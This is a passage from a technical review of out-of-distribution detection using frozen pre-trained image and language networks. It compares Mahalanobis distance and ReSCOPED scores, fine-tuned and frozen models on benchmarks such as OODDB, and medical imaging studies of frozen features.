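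If the features followed a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, $s(z)$ would be $-z$ and $T$ would be $\lVert z\rVert^2/d$. With 1,024 dimensions, nearly all familiar inputs would have feature vectors with a length close to 32 and a $T$ close to 1. An input at the centre would have the highest density, but its $T$ would be 0, which is very unusual. ReSCOPED therefore rejects inputs whose $T$ is unusually high or low compared with familiar examples.

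The following AUROCs are for three sizes of DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD sets for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The first figure in each cell is for the Mahalanobis distance and the second for ReSCOPED:

| DINOv3 | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86.4%, 86.4% | 71.4%, 61.7% | 70.0%, 61.2% |
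| Base | 92.3%, 91.9% | 79.5%, 82.9% | 80.0%, 83.8% |
| Large | 97.0%, 96.9% | 86.5%, 85.5% | 90.8%, 91.0% |

Near-OOD detection improved with network size, and the average gap between the two detectors on the ImageNet-200 tests shrank from 9.3 points to 0.5. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, ReSCOPED on the large network reached 94.3%. In 2021, Sehwag and colleagues' label-free detector had reached 69.6% on that pair, using a network trained only on CIFAR-100.

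The results on text were similar but less consistent. On CLINC, Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 79.1% with BERT to 90.3% with the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a recent language model. But when the task was to distinguish SST reviews from texts from other sources, BERT scored slightly higher than Qwen3, at 96.5% to 95.1%. Larger image networks weren't better on every test either. When the task was to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers, Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 99.7% with the small DINOv3 to 98.3% with the large one.

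Barkley and colleagues show that new frozen networks can match older fine-tuned ones, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion that strong detection no longer requires fine-tuning or labels. They compare DINOv3 with earlier fine-tuned vision transformers, and Qwen3 with adapted versions of BERT. They don't fine-tune DINOv3 or Qwen3, which might have improved or harmed detection in either model. On the SST test, the best adapted BERT reached 98.1%, ahead of every frozen model.

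These detectors add little computation when the system already uses a frozen network for its main task, because they reuse the features that network computes. The Mahalanobis distance then needs no second pass through the network, and ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds for the largest Qwen3 model tested. A system could use such a detector to screen a request before the language model starts its answer. If the system runs a fine-tuned model instead, it also has to run the frozen network, as in GNOME.

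The study supports keeping a frozen pre-trained model as a detector, but it doesn't show that the pre-training should be contrastive, because none of its networks learned from a contrastive loss like SimCLR's. DINO and its successors train a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on another view of the same image. The other image network learned from ImageNet labels, BERT learned to predict hidden words, and Qwen3 learned to predict the next word.

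### Where fine-tuning still wins

Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, did test contrastive networks, and on harder tasks. Their benchmark, OODDB, randomly splits the classes of one dataset into ID and OOD, as in Yang and colleagues' Adjacent OOD detection. The datasets cover textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models and everyday objects. These are average AUROCs, with each image scored by its distance to reference images of the ID classes:

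| Pre-training | Contrastive loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, frozen | Yes | 53.3% |
| SupCon, frozen | Yes, with labels | 59.2% |
| CSI, frozen | Yes | 64.3% |
| Cross-entropy on ImageNet, frozen | No | 72.0% |
| DINO, frozen | No | 73.0% |
| DINOv2, frozen | In part | 79.8% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | In part | 88.6% |

Cappio Borlino and colleagues describe DINOv2 as combining contrastive learning with predicting hidden image patches, though its main loss is the self-matching loss from DINO.

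Fine-tuning DINOv2 added almost nine points. SimCLR's low score suggests that contrastive training alone is not a good reason to keep a network frozen. SimCLR, SupCon and CSI were trained on ImageNet, but the detector then had to tell apart car models or types of fabric. Sehwag and colleagues instead trained SimCLR on the ID images themselves. We can't tell from the OODDB result whether fine-tuning would have helped SimCLR, because Cappio Borlino and colleagues fine-tuned only stronger networks.

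Fine-tuning's advantage disappeared on far-OOD images. With ImageNet as the ID data and scenes, textures and plants as the OOD data, frozen DINOv2 had an AUROC of 92.5% and an FPR95 of 31.6%, while the best fine-tuned figures were 90.4% and 41.6%. The pattern for images is therefore much the same as for text.

In a third set of tests, all the test images had a different style from the reference images, and the detector had to accept familiar classes in the new style. Fine-tuning DINOv2 raised AUROC from 71.3% to 74.8% but also raised FPR95 from 80.8% to 83.2%. Averaging the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights equally gave an AUROC of 78.6%, and 89.1% on the tests without a change of style. The averaged model needs only one pass per input, so it takes less computation than combining scores. However, for smaller networks pre-trained on ImageNet alone, averaging the weights was considerably worse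 than fine-tuning.

Frozen CLIP did best under the change of style, with 81.7%. Its detector compared each image with the names of the ID classes and used no reference images, so their style couldn't affect the result. The same detector was weaker on textures, aerial photographs and car models, possibly because CLIP's text encoder represents their names poorly.

### Medical images

Specialised fields are a harder test for frozen models, because the difference that matters may be small or rare in the pre-training data. *CLASP* (2026) tests frozen medical versions of CLIP on tissue slides, chest X-rays and brain scans. These models were trained contrastively on medical images and text. For the X-rays, normal lungs and pneumonia count as ID, images with other findings have semantic shift, and images of children have non-semantic shift. This design can reveal the trade-off between the two kinds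 of shift.

The results on the brain scans are harder to interpret because the healthy scans come from one collection and the scans with tumours from another. A detector could separate them by differences in equipment or processing without responding to the tumours. Testing it on scans of healthy people from the second collection would show whether it relies on those differences.

*Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports that the features of frozen models lose information about small lesions. It trains linear classifiers on the features of five such models, including RAD-DINO, which learned from about 880,000 chest X-rays. It also fine-tunes an ordinary ResNet-50 end to end to check that the pixels contain the signal. If the frozen features have lost a small lesion, no score computed from them can detect it, and averaging that score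 with a fine-tuned model's, as GNOME does, only weakens the fine-tuned model's score.
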